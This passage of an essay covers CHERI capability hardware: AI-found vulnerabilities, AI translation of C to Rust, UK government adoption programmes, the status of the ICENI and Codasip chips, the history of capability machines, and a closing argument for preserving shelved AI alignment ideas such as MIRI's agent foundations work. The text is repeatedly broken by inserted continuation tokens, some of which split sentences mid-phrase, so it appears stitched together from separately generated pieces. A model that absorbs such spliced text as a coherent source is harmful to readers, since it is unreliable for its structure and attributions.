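The C version doesn't show that `n` is the length of the buffer, or whether other code may be using the buffer. The Rust version includes the length with the reference, much as a CHERI pointer includes its bounds, and guarantees that nothing else is using the buffer. A translator has to work out both facts from the rest of the program. If it copies the C pointers into unsafe Rust instead, the result is hardly safer than the original.

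### AI that finds bugs and AI that rewrites code

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a preview of Mythos, an AI system that finds unknown vulnerabilities and writes attacks that exploit them. Anthropic said it found "primarily memory safety vulnerabilities". One flaw in FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747, let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network by overflowing a buffer on the kernel's stack.

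Two groups used this flaw to test hardware defences. Intel modified the FreeBSD kernel to use a shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses that functions return to. This stopped a published attack that worked without the protection. Davis (2026) reports in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that a Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack on CheriBSD. CHERI stopped the overflow before it changed any memory. In both tests the kernel halted, so an attacker could still have crashed the machine.

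Both groups were promoting their own technology, but the tests show a real difference. The shadow stack reacts only after an overflow has changed a return address. CHERI would stop an overflow that changed a variable such as `is_admin`, but the shadow stack would not detect it. However, Intel ran its test on a processor already on sale.

Such defences are more useful if attackers can find flaws faster than developers can fix them and users can install the fixes, because the hardware blocks a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. Developers can use the same AI systems to search their own code before releasing it, but that does not protect devices that rarely receive updates.

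AI that translates C into memory-safe languages weakens the case for CHERI, whose great advantage is that it can protect C code with few changes. Joly and Amar (2021), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, explained that Microsoft was interested in hardware even though safe languages already existed because it was "too costly to rewrite everything". As AI makes rewriting cheaper, there will be less C code left to protect.

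AI could also make it easier to port programs to CHERI, where the hard part is often finding the few lines that need to change. This would help CHERI less than easier translation helps Rust, because developers can translate one component at a time into Rust and run it on the computers they already have, whereas a CHERI port protects only people with a CHERI processor.

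## Adoption since Morello

By December 2026, few people outside research had a CHERI processor. Arm had distributed Morello only for experiments. SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up, had made its first CHERI microcontrollers and was taking orders for them. Both chips came out of Digital Security by Design, a British government programme that originally planned to bring CHERI to phones.

### What Digital Security by Design achieved

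The government launched the programme in 2019 with £70 million and expected industry to add more than £117 million. It hoped to break a deadlock in which neither chip makers nor software developers had a reason to go first. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results:

| Measure | Target | Result by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Private co-investment** | £117 million | over £238 million |
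| **Money from other parts of government** | £6 million | £30 million |
| **Postgraduate degrees** | 30 | 54 |
| **New jobs** | 100 | 405 |
| **Companies that evaluated Morello positively** | 200 | target missed |
| **Private research and development for CHERI products** | £800 million by 2027 | not yet reached |

The programme easily met its targets for money, training and jobs, but no product based on its technology was in use. Its three devices, Morello and two smaller boards called Sonata and Symphony, were all prototypes for research and testing. Its projects had also produced more than 31 programs and tools, which were hard to sell without a commercial chip to run them on.

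Nearly £132 million of the private money was "aligned" investment, which companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on related work outside the funded projects. The total therefore indicates interest in CHERI, but not how much companies paid into the programme.

UKRI's evaluators relied largely on programme documents and on interviews with outside experts and people who had run the programme or its projects. Many of the interviewees had reason to present the programme favourably, so the finding that nothing had reached the market is more convincing than the forecast that the £800 million target could probably be met. That forecast also depended on a CHERI chip becoming available for commercial products.

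The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a reference design, a processor design that other companies build into their own chips. The main phone operating systems could then have used it, and CHERI would have spread with new phones. The evaluators considered this unlikely in the medium term. They thought the technology was sound, but that updating existing software would take a prohibitive amount of work, which nobody would do unless a major supplier of phones or software asked for it.

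### Arm's own position

On its web page about Morello, Arm calls the technology an early-stage research project and says the company "has no roadmap or plan" to include it in any current or future product or architecture. The page gives no reason.

The page is undated, but it describes boards shipping in 2022 as still to come, so the statement probably dates from around then. It shows that Arm had not committed to CHERI when it released the prototype. It is weaker evidence of what Arm thought in 2026, after several years of results from the boards.

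*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives commercial reasons for CHERI's slow adoption in phones. CHERI would have to compete for space on a phone's chip with features that customers want more. New phone chips are also slow and expensive to design, and a few companies control the operating systems. Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft all knew about CHERI, so lack of awareness did not hold it back in this market.

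### The market in 2024, sector by sector

The researchers identified 394 firms that might design CHERI into chips or benefit from using it. By contrast, they counted 136 companies, with an estimated 875 people, that already had some experience of it. Most were in Britain, and the people who knew about CHERI tended to be engineers and security specialists, not the executives who approve new products. The study assessed five markets in detail:

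| Sector | Prospects for CHERI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Phones and tablets** | low in the near term | competition for chip space, large body of existing software |
| **Telecoms infrastructure** | strong benefits, slow adoption | expensive equipment that operators seldom replace |
| **Embedded systems and connected devices** | most likely to adopt first | simpler chips, less existing software |
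| **Defence** | interest and possible government orders | security needs, though users may not be able to share results |
| **Cars** | some likelihood | strong need for security, but complex supply chains and regulations |

An embedded system is a computer inside another product, such as a heating controller or a factory machine. Its processor is usually cheaper to design than a phone's, and companies can start from open-source designs. According to DSIT, the best case would be a new product whose developers write all its code for CHERI from the start.

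A long service life is another reason to pay for protection. If a factory controller stays in use for many years, its maker has to keep finding flaws and distributing fixes, and its owner may have to stop work to install them. A chip that makes some of those fixes less urgent could save more than it adds to the price. The study suggested that makers of cheap consumer devices could instead recover their costs by selling in large volumes.

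These were judgements about likely buyers, and the study did not formally estimate the market's size. But the programme had already begun moving in the same direction. For the last group of companies in its trial scheme, it replaced Morello with Sonata, a board that imitates a CHERI microcontroller on an FPGA and cost about £330.

### Why a microcontroller is easier

CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, is the main CHERI design for microcontrollers, complete small computers on a single chip. Microsoft released it as open source in 2023, and several companies now develop it. The project designed the instruction set, the compiler conventions and a small operating system together, so it could leave out much of what a phone or server needs:

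- It has no MMU, so only capabilities keep the compartments apart.
- It is a 32-bit design, so a capability takes up 64 bits instead of 128.
- It is based on RV32E, a version of RISC-V with 16 registers where the usual version has 32. Calls between compartments are faster because the switcher has fewer registers to save and clear.
- Version 1.0 has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic and does such calculations in software. The developers plan to let later versions hold floating-point numbers in the existing registers, which would speed up the arithmetic without slowing down calls.

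CHERI also offers a larger advantage on chips that lack an MMU. A phone already separates one application from another, and CHERI adds finer protection. Many microcontrollers have little separation of any kind, so a flaw in the code that handles network messages may expose everything else on the chip.

CHERIoT's developers also had no equivalent of the Linux kernel or the KDE desktop to preserve. A manufacturer may still have to adapt old C code, but only for that one device, and it does not have to wait for thousands of independent developers to update their applications.

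The CHERIoT project published version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. The instruction set had not changed since December 2024, and the developers were confident that they could support it for the next decade. The release came months later than planned because a bug prevented them from generating a readable PDF and, by the time it was fixed, the developer responsible had forgotten about the release.

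Two processor designs implement the specification. CHERIoT Ibex starts at most one instruction per clock cycle, and the larger CHERIoT Kudu can start two. The project compares this range to that of Arm's microcontroller processors.

### Is ICENI shipping?

SCI Semiconductor's ICENI is the first manufactured chip to implement CHERIoT. The company's founders include David Chisnall, who worked on CHERIoT at Microsoft. ICENI's schedule has slipped several times.

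lowRISC, a non-profit that develops open-source chip designs, had worked with SCI on the design underlying ICENI. In April 2025, lowRISC (2025) forecast that ICENI would be commercially available that year. The same month, Ferris and Povey (2025) forecast in *Project Sunburst* that the first chips would arrive in the last quarter of 2025 and high volumes in the first quarter of 2026. In November the first chips were still on their way from the factory, and SCI expected mass production in 2026.

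In March 2026, Chisnall reported in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* that chips from the first batch were working on development boards. They ran at up to 250 MHz, below the 300 MHz forecast earlier. Three weeks later, when high-volume production should have been under way, a conference presentation still described ICENI as a prototype.

By September, SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, according to *Start-up behind world’s first ‘memory-safe’ chip raises £5m*, an announcement by Mercia, one of SCI's investors. The company had 35 employees and had just raised £5 million to increase production. Mercia also called ICENI the first chip based on CHERI, although Morello had appeared four years earlier.

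The announcement does not give the number of chips or mention any deliveries. Orders worth £2 million could mean a million chips at £2 each or 20,000 at £100, and they might include development boards. In November 2026, Hackett still wrote in a short trade magazine item, *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), that the company "is developing" ICENI products. The chip exists and has customers, but the evidence does not establish that SCI is shipping it in volume or that anyone is selling a finished product that contains it.

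### Codasip and the other makers

Unlike SCI, Codasip licensed its processor designs to companies that made their own chips. It demonstrated CHERI in its X730 in 2023, before ICENI existed, but a licensed design reaches users only if a customer builds a chip from it and puts that chip in a product.

Codasip sold its processor design business to the American chip maker Onsemi in April 2026, after trying for a year to sell the company. XPU.pub's *Codasip Pivots Away from RISC-V IP* reports that Codasip will continue to license its CHERI technology and will begin selling its own CHERI chips, mainly for defence and critical infrastructure. Selling chips brings in dollars per chip, compared with cents from licensing.

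XPU.pub attributes Codasip's difficulties largely to the number of companies competing to license ordinary RISC-V processors and to Europe's relatively small electronics industry, so the sale is not clear evidence that customers rejected CHERI. CHERI set Codasip apart from those competitors but did not attract enough customers to save the licensing business. Codasip now has to manufacture and sell a new product while it changes its business.

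Other CHERI chips are at earlier stages. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* describes awards of almost £15 million to three organizations. EnSilica is designing a microcontroller for networks in cars and factories, and SCI a faster, Kudu-based successor to ICENI. The third award will help lowRISC make a CHERI version of CVA6 ready for commercial use. CVA6 is a 64-bit processor that can run Linux. According to the previous summer's evaluation, Secqai, another British company, was expected to offer a CHERI product by early 2026.

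### A standard, a compiler and an operating system

SCI, Codasip and lowRISC all build on RISC-V, which allows designers to add their own features. If every company added capabilities in its own way, compilers and operating systems would need a separate version for each. RISC-V International is therefore standardizing a common CHERI base, provisionally named "Y". A base is the minimum set of instructions and registers that every processor of that kind must have. The existing bases are called I and E, and Y would be a base whose registers can hold capabilities.

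The standard was still an unratified draft in August 2026. ICENI uses CHERIoT 1.0, which predates the standard. The CHERIoT project intends to move version 2.0 to the Y base without requiring changes to programs' source code. Developers should then be able to recompile their software for later chips, but programs already compiled for ICENI may not run on them.

CHERI's C and C++ compilers are modified versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework that many companies use, and developers have had to keep them in step with the main project. The CHERIoT version that Ferris and Povey announced in early 2025 was based on LLVM 18, around the time the main project released version 20. Support for Rust was also incomplete, and one of the awards that UKRI describes pays SCI to finish it. Until that work is done, developers cannot take full advantage of combining Rust with CHERI.

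Linux on CHERI needs more software and a chip that can be used in products. CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* describes Codasip's processors as coming with a "complete ecosystem" that includes CHERI Linux, but Codasip's engineers were still porting revocation to Linux in April 2026. Morello can run Linux, but Arm does not sell it for use in products, and ICENI is too small to run Linux.

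*CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), the presentation that describes ICENI as a prototype, gives interim results from a government-funded study of adoption. The first of the five main obstacles it lists is the supply of chips, including any that can run Linux. Others are standards, Linux software and programming tools. All of these are also among the study's main advances, because work on each had begun but was not finished. Finney works for the CHERI Alliance, which has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

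Two smaller operating systems, FreeBSD and Zephyr, may be ready sooner. The government is paying Capabilities Limited to prepare CheriBSD's security features for inclusion in the main version of FreeBSD. If FreeBSD's maintainers accept the changes, manufacturers that already use FreeBSD will no longer need a separate research version to get them. The government is also paying the University of Birmingham to improve CHERI support in Zephyr, which runs on many embedded devices.

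### The government looks for first customers

After Digital Security by Design, the British government turned to finding buyers. DSIT's *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (2025), a call for bids from contractors, states that the programme had made CHERI commercially viable but that private companies underinvest in memory safety. It warns that without further help, the work could become outdated before anyone used it. Calling CHERI commercially viable was optimistic, because there was no commercial chip to buy in April 2025.

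The government's case for CHERI also uses at least one poor example. DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world and caused $5.4 billion in direct losses. The software had read past the end of an array inside the Windows kernel. CHERI would have stopped the read, but the computers would probably still have crashed. To keep them running, Windows would have had to confine the security software to a compartment and recover when it failed.

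PA Consulting, a management consultancy, won the contract. It examined seven sectors and identified 25 high-risk systems that CHERI could protect, then narrowed these to six that might be ready soon. Fifteen organizations signed letters of support, though such letters are not orders. In March 2026, Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, announced four projects that were due to start the next month:

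- a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations, to prevent hidden transfers of data
- a module that provides reliable positioning and timing for defence and infrastructure when satellite navigation fails
- controllers that adjust when homes and businesses use electricity
- an upgrade to Reclose2, equipment that restores power after faults in local electricity networks

The plan is to turn these four prototypes into complete systems, tested in their intended settings, during a phase that runs until March 2030. All four are specialized devices for sectors where a security failure can be very expensive, so they will not bring CHERI to phones or ordinary computers even if every project succeeds.

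PA Consulting and DSIT also launched a "CHERI Adoption Collective" to bring buyers and suppliers together (PA Consulting, 2026). Its members include the telecoms company BT and the electricity companies National Grid and SSE, along with Codasip, EnSilica and SCI. BT, National Grid and SSE are much larger potential customers than the small firms that tried Morello, but the launch announcement included no purchases. At a conference the same spring, Finn (2026) was still asking CHERI's supporters for "clear evidence-based adoption stories" (*DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*).

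Ravishankar reports that suppliers are more willing to invest when several buyers express interest together, and that projects advance fastest when they have a target date, such as the start of a new regulation or the planned replacement of old equipment. An electricity company that has just installed new controllers may not need more for many years.

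## Why the idea waited

How long capabilities waited depends on the dates one chooses. Dennis and Van Horn defined them in 1966, and Watson and colleagues date the CAP project from 1970 to 1977. CHERI began in 2010, Morello appeared in 2022, and SCI Semiconductor had orders for ICENI by September 2026. These dates give nine possible gaps, in years:

| Starting point | To the start of CHERI | To Morello | To orders for ICENI |
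|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition, 1966** | 44 | 56 | 60 |
| **Start of CAP, 1970** | 40 | 52 | 56 |
| **End of CAP, 1977** | 33 | 45 | 49 |

All nine exaggerate the gap in work on capability hardware. IBM delivered the System/38 from 1980, Intel sold the 432 from 1981, the British armed forces were still using the Plessey 250 in 1984, and the M-Machine's designers published their guarded pointers in 1994. After 1977, the longest interval between these projects was the 16 years from guarded pointers to CHERI.

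Capabilities also stayed in use. IBM removed the rights from pointers in its customers' programs, but its operating system kept using capabilities internally. KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 enforced them in software. *Capabilities Revisited* (2010), by CHERI founders Neumann and Watson, adds that Apple's Mac OS X used the objects that carry messages between programs as capabilities.

The wait was for a processor that anyone could buy and that used capabilities as the pointers in ordinary compiled programs, not for capabilities in general. CAP and the Plessey 250 did not attempt this, since they kept capabilities apart from other data. Guarded pointers came much closer, 32 years before the orders for ICENI.

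Some delay is normal for a change this deep. Multics was designed around paged memory in 1965, but Intel's personal computer processors did not support paging until the 80386 in 1985, 20 years later. One case is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a wait of 32 years needs less explaining than one of 60.

### Hardware and table lookups

The simplest explanation is that capabilities were too slow and too expensive. Reading data on CAP could require looking up four table entries first, and Hydra's procedure calls took tens of milliseconds. Tags avoided some of the tables but required extra memory, and Wilkes and Needham expected memory to become the most expensive part of a computer.

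In 2017 Watson and colleagues described one of CHERI's main aims as separating address translation from memory protection. The MMU already translated addresses using tables. With the two separated, protection could become a fixed amount of work on the pointer, however much memory two programs shared. The team's original tag table added roughly 10 percent to memory accesses, and the two-level table reduced this to below 2 percent. Better manufacturing had also made it cheaper to use part of a chip for security.

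But the M-Machine had already removed the table lookups in 1994, and its guarded pointers were no larger than ordinary 64-bit pointers apart from the tag. If lookups had been the only obstacle, someone should have built a commercial processor with guarded pointers soon afterwards. The overhead of the early designs helps explain what happened to CAP and the 432, but it can't explain the delay after 1994.

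### C, Unix and flat memory

Users of early capability machines had to start again with new software. Semiconductor Engineering's *Capabilities In CAP, CHERI, And Morello* points out that CAP had novel hardware and needed its own compilers and operating system, whereas CHERI extends existing ones. Later designs had to deal with C, whose programs treat memory as one long row of numbered bytes and pointers as numbers. The M-Machine would have stopped any program that moved a pointer outside its array, even briefly. In *An Interview with Peter G. Neumann* (Farrow, 2017), Neumann, who led the SRI side of CHERI, calls compatibility the "huge difference" between CHERI and his own earlier capability design.

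The problem with this explanation is its timing. C did not exist when Cambridge began CAP in 1970, and Unix was barely a year old. Unix began after Bell Labs left the Multics project in 1969, when Ken Thompson found an unused PDP-7 minicomputer and wrote a thousand-line operating system kernel for a single user. Neumann recalls suggesting at lunch that Thompson use what he had learned from Multics to support several users. Thompson came back the next day with another thousand lines.

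Incompatibility with C therefore cannot explain why the machines of the 1970s failed to spread. It became a stronger obstacle every year afterwards, as companies wrote more C. The scarcity of capability machines may also have contributed to the incompatibility, because C suited the computers people had. C's designers might have made different choices about pointers if capability machines had been common.

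### Buyers without attackers

Many computers of the 1970s served one organization, with terminals in its own buildings. Their owners worried more about mistakes and breakdowns than about intruders, so a machine that stopped intruders was of little use to them. Plessey wanted capabilities mainly for reliability. Levy thought most builders of capability systems cared more about sharing than security.

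By 2010 this had changed. Neumann and Watson put new threats first among their reasons for trying again, citing the spread of networked computers into phones, cars and infrastructure. In 2017 Watson and colleagues added that companies doing business online could lose money directly through an attack, sometimes enough to threaten their existence.

Yet the threat was obvious long before 2010. In 1988 the Morris worm, which spread partly by overflowing a buffer, disrupted a substantial part of the early internet. Some customers had wanted secure computers even earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was paying for Neumann's work on a capability system in 1973.

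Demand for capability hardware was weak because buyers who wanted fewer attacks could get some relief without it. Software makers issued patches, placed check values on the stack to detect overflows, and loaded programs at unpredictable addresses. These defences were incomplete, but each was far easier to adopt than a new processor. Watson and colleagues argued that the defences were becoming a burden because they slowed programs down and their use of randomness made faults harder to reproduce.

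### Chips waiting for software

According to DSIT, market forces also failed to produce secure hardware because chip makers will not build chips that have no software, developers will not write software for chips that do not exist, and consumers do not ask for either because they know little about the risks. David Chisnall describes the same circular dependency in CHERIoT's retrospective. New kinds of software need CHERI to be widespread, which first requires CHERI chips that run existing software.

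A small example with invented numbers shows why everyone might wait even if everyone would gain from acting. Suppose a chip maker and a software company must each spend 2 on CHERI, and each earns 5 if both do so and nothing otherwise. The first number in each cell is the chip maker's profit and the second is the software company's:

| | Software company adapts its code | Software company waits |
|---|---|---|
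| **Chip maker builds** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **Chip maker waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both are waiting, neither can gain by moving alone. Let p be the probability that the software company adapts its code. The chip maker expects to earn 5p − 2, so it should build only if p is greater than 0.4. If buyers must also want the chip, and they and the software company each act independently with probability p, the chip maker expects to earn 5p² − 2, and p must exceed about 0.63. Each additional party raises this threshold, which makes waiting more attractive.

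Compatibility reduces the chip maker's potential loss. If the chip also runs old programs, the maker can sell it as an ordinary processor even without new software, and recover 1.5 of the 2 it spent. Its loss from moving alone falls to 0.5, so building the chip is worthwhile if 3p − 0.5(1 − p) is positive, which means p need only exceed about 0.14. Neumann and Watson made this argument without the arithmetic when they called hybrid design "key to the adoption argument".

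The industry has solved similar coordination problems before. AMD's 64-bit version of Intel's instruction set spread quickly because the same chips ran existing 32-bit programs well. According to Watson and colleagues, that transition and the need to support both Intel and Arm processors had accustomed developers to small disruptions of the kind CHERI requires. Coordination is therefore an obstacle mainly when early adopters gain nothing from moving first.

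This explanation fits Apple less well. Apple designs its own processors, operating systems and compilers, and it knew about CHERI, so it had much less need to wait for others. In 2025 it introduced a form of memory tagging instead. Apple still depends on outside developers for applications, but its choice suggests that even a company able to coordinate most of the transition may prefer a defence that requires fewer changes to existing software.

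### The 432's reputation and the rise of RISC

In July 2014, the Linux news site LWN.net posted *The CHERI capability model*, a short item about a new CHERI paper. The first comment, from BrucePerens, was "Remember the IAPX-432?" Another reader claimed that a procedure call on the 432 took 20 milliseconds, more than 60 times the 300 microseconds it actually took on even the early prototypes.

The 432 went on sale just as computer designers were turning against complicated processors. In 1980 David Patterson and David Ditzel argued for the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC. They reasoned that compilers used only a fraction of a complicated instruction set, so a processor with simple instructions and a good compiler would be faster. By 1984 a Berkeley project called SOAR was running Smalltalk, a language built entirely around objects, on a simple chip of 35,000 transistors. *The computer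 at the bottom of a canal* (Allan, 2026) cites this as evidence that objects did not need elaborate hardware.

RISC designs also did without microcode, which CAP had relied on to follow its chain of tables. Neumann and Watson recall that security researchers then turned to microkernels, small operating system kernels that leave most services to separate programs. This shift moved capabilities from hardware into software.

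Allan's main subject is the Rekursiv, a processor that the Scottish hi-fi company Linn brought out in 1988. Its programs referred to each object by a 40-bit number instead of a memory address, and the hardware checked the type and bounds of every access, so the machine was at least closely related to the capability computers. Linn had its own money and roughly £10 million from the British government. It claimed remarkable speeds based on its own simulations, but nobody reproduced them independently.

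Capability machines had to compete with ordinary microprocessors, which were improving quickly. Allan cites a growth rate in speed of about 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. At that rate, a company that spent four years designing a chip would face rivals about 5.3 times as fast as those on sale when it began. A large manufacturer might keep up, but a small one with an unusual design and few customers could hardly afford to.

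By the same figure, a capability processor that improved as quickly as the rest but stayed 20 percent slower would have left its users only about five months behind. They might have tolerated that if the processor had been compatible and had sold enough to pay for regular new versions, but unusual machines risked falling further behind each year.

Competition from fast, cheap chips is better supported than reputation as a cause. A few comments from 2014 show what some programmers remembered, but not why chip companies made their decisions. The commenters also disagreed, and one would gladly have accepted a fivefold slowdown in exchange for strong security. Intel, which had the most reason to be embarrassed, still patented a tagged memory for capabilities in 1991. Simple processors were not bad for capabilities in the end, since CHERI, in which the R stands for RISC, has instructions that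 follow RISC principles.

### Inventions that came later

All the explanations so far assume that a good idea was available and people failed to use it. It may instead have been unfinished. CHERI's own history supports this, because the founders did not have a workable design when they began:

| What CHERI needed | When the team had it |
|---|---|
| **Pointers that can move back and forth within their bounds** | around 2014 |
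| **Capabilities of 128 bits instead of 256** | 2015 |
| **A full set of ordinary user programs compiled as pure-capability code** | 2019 |
| **Revocation that works well on large programs** | 2020 |

Capabilities were impractical as C pointers without the first two. An engineer who rejected capabilities for C programs in 1990 may have been right about the designs available then.

But none of these inventions seems to have required a scientific discovery that was out of reach before 2010. Guarded pointers encoded bounds in a few bits in 1994. System/38 showed how to keep tags on disk in the late 1970s. In 1974, Redell considered searching memory for old capabilities, though he thought it impractical. A well-funded team later found most of the solutions within ten years of starting to look, so the delay may have been due to a lack of funding for this work.

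Some of the team's tools were new. Neumann and Watson emphasize FPGAs. Even fairly powerful boards cost only a few thousand dollars, so a university group could build a processor, run a real operating system on it, find out what went wrong and change the design. The team was also free to modify open-source compilers and operating systems.

In his interview with Farrow, Neumann contrasted CHERI with Multics, whose hardware was largely frozen early on, so the software developers had to work around it. CHERI's instruction set went through six major versions between 2010 and 2017 as problems appeared in the compiler and operating system. CAP's builders could rewrite its microcode, but they lacked decades of other people's C programs to test it with.

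### Six machines and five conditions

The explanations can be compared by asking which favourable conditions each machine had. The entries below are judgements, and some would be open to dispute:

| | Cheap checks | Runs existing code | Buyer demand | One firm controls the stack | Patient funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plessey 250** | yes, once a capability is loaded | no | yes, for reliability | yes | unclear | sold for a narrow purpose |
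| **CAP** | partly | no | not for sale | yes, a university | yes | worked, stayed in Cambridge |
| **System/38** | unmeasured | partly, after conversion | yes, for a business computer | yes | yes | sold, rights later removed from users' pointers |
| **iAPX 432** | no | no | little | no | yes | few sold |
| **M-Machine** | yes | not reliably | not for sale | yes, a university | unclear | stayed in research |
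| **CHERI** | mostly | yes | some | no | yes | prototypes and first orders |

No single missing condition is enough to explain the wait, since each was present in a machine that did not spread. The M-Machine checked capabilities with little overhead, and CAP and the 432 had years of funding. Plessey and IBM controlled their whole systems and found buyers, but other manufacturers did not follow them. CHERI runs existing code and still has few users, though it is too early to treat that as final.

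The 432's reputation does not fully explain the delay either, because the Plessey 250 and CAP were working before the 432 existed and had not started a trend. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because CAP had been running a complete operating system for only about five years when the 432 went on sale.

Capability machines could sell without running existing code. The Plessey 250 controlled equipment that needed its own programs anyway, and IBM supplied nearly everything its customers used. But both machines had a controlling firm and willing buyers, so the table cannot show whether the firm or the buyers mattered more. It also cannot separate compatibility from coordination, because CHERI was designed to be compatible in order to address the coordination problem. Funding and invention are hard to separate too, because the inventions CHERI needed came only after its funding began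 in 2010. The effects of the 432's bad reputation and RISC's success are also hard to separate, because both date from the same decade.

Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and there are only six machines, so the cases cannot prove any one explanation. The most plausible explanation that fits them is that the main obstacle changed over time. In the 1970s, capability machines needed new software and had few customers who feared attack. In the 1980s and 1990s, they had to compete with ordinary chips that improved every year, while the amount of C code in the world grew. By 2010 there was demand but no design that suited C, and finding one took a decade of paid work.

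### What DARPA's question allowed

DARPA's question about what researchers would change in computing was unusually open. The "C" in its CRASH programme stood for "clean-slate". SRI International's *CRASH-worthy Trustworthy Systems R&D (CTSRD)* (2020), the project's final report to its funders, describes an effort to innovate "with relatively few constraints". Operating system researchers usually have to accept the processor as it is, but here they could redesign the processor, the compiler and the operating system together.

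CHERI's founders used this freedom to keep as much as they could. In their December 2010 paper, they already planned a processor that could run both hybrid and pure-capability code. A web browser could then protect its JavaScript interpreter with capabilities and leave the rest of its code unchanged. The hybrid idea came from Capsicum, which Watson had just added to Unix in the same gradual way.

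Watson and colleagues started with a purer capability design for CHERI and adapted it only as far as existing software required. In 2017 they explained that instruction sets last because so much software depends on them, so customers prefer a platform that disrupts less. A new one has to offer a dramatic improvement, and users and most developers should hardly notice the change. The team hoped that CHERI could be "slid under" systems such as Apple's iOS and Google's Android.

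The founders predicted the market less well. In 2010 they thought the era of "compatibility at all costs" in processor design was ending, because phones and tablets used many kinds of hardware and had broken with old software. They still designed for compatibility, which turned out to be wise. By 2024 DSIT considered phones among the least promising markets, partly because of their existing software.

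Besides asking an unusual question, DARPA funded the work for an unusually long time. The contract ran from September 2010 to September 2019, and in 2017 the founders joked that they were "seven years into a 4-year project". Further DARPA programmes paid for work on formal proof and on devices that access memory directly. The team spent the last few years of the contract mostly transferring the technology to Arm, and the plan for Morello became public in the contract's final week. A four-year project would have ended in 2014, when capabilities still took 256 bits and no method of revocation worked well on large programs.

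### The people who carried the idea

Neumann's career connects CHERI to the earliest work in this history. In May 1965, he attended the first meeting of the Multics team, and that summer he designed its file system with Robert Daley. He later moved to SRI, where he worked on the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) for the NSA from 1973 to 1980.

PSOS was a detailed formal specification for hardware and software together. It had 17 layers, each depending only on those below it, and the designers intended the lowest seven to be hardware. Farrow's interview describes the two instructions at the very bottom:

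1. One created a new capability with the privileges the program asked for.
2. The other copied an existing capability, giving the copy the same privileges or fewer.

The second instruction is an early form of CHERI's monotonicity, which CHERI extended to bounds. CHERI also took from PSOS the idea that hardware could protect capabilities for objects of programmer-defined types. It dropped the PSOS scheme of giving each capability an identifier that remained unique for the life of the processor. Neumann told Farrow that the scheme was "conceptually simple but not very practical".

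The PSOS contract produced a design, and three more years of the project supported early work on PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The CHERI team later wrote a formal description of its instruction set in PVS.

The link to Cambridge was also personal. In 2023 Watson and colleagues thanked the late David Wheeler, who had been in charge of CAP's hardware, and the late Paul Karger for conversations about CAP and capability systems. Wheeler died in December 2004, so the conversations with him took place more than five years before CHERI began. Karger had helped add military secrecy rules to Multics before writing his 1988 doctoral thesis on capability systems at Cambridge. Miller and colleagues found both sides of the argument about confinement in that thesis.

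The same acknowledgements list an outside group that oversaw the project. It included Andrew Herbert, who had designed CAP's second protection system about 30 years earlier; Tom Van Vleck, who had worked on Multics; and Samuel Weber, who had helped to prove that EROS could confine a program.

Acknowledgements are partly a courtesy, and they don't show which decisions these people influenced. Much of the knowledge was also in print. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), which the CHERI team cited, described the main early machines in enough detail for someone who hadn't worked on them to learn from them. The team learned how to compress bounds from a paper on low-fat pointers by researchers outside Cambridge and SRI.

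Nobody could learn from books or conversations about mistakes that no one had yet made. For example, converting pointers to offsets caused trouble only when CHERI's developers compiled large C programs that way.

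## What the case says about shelved ideas in AI alignment

Like capability hardware, AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has unfinished ideas that may outlast the groups that worked on them. Nobody appears to have used capability hardware to argue for preserving those ideas, so the argument below is new. It has four premises:

1. People sometimes drop a sound idea because something around it is missing, such as cheap memory, compatible software or willing buyers.
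2. People dropped some alignment ideas for this reason, and not because the ideas were wrong.
3. The missing conditions may appear later.
4. When they do, researchers can resume an idea sooner if they can still find its records, its tools and some of the people who understood it.

If all four are true, it is worth paying something to keep dropped alignment ideas in a state that others can resume.

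Capability hardware shows that people do drop sound ideas and that the conditions those ideas lacked can arrive later. It is weaker evidence that good records speed up a revival, because CHERI still needed about ten years of funded work and nobody knows how long it would have taken without Levy's book or Neumann's memory.

The level of detail in the record also matters. Colwell's study of the 432 and Almes's study of Hydra showed which faults were avoidable, which someone who knew only that both systems were slow would have missed. Notes on an alignment idea would similarly need to explain what the idea assumes, which attempts failed, and whether the idea itself was to blame.

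### Three ideas that stalled

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealized agent should reason and make decisions, for example when it is part of the world it reasons about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this its focus in 2013, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). In 2017 it turned mainly to alignment research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research and parted ways with the agent foundations team.

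MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". On this account, the missing condition was time, which fits the analogy with capability hardware. But a staff member added in a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular, so MIRI doubted the idea itself as well as whether there was enough time to develop it.

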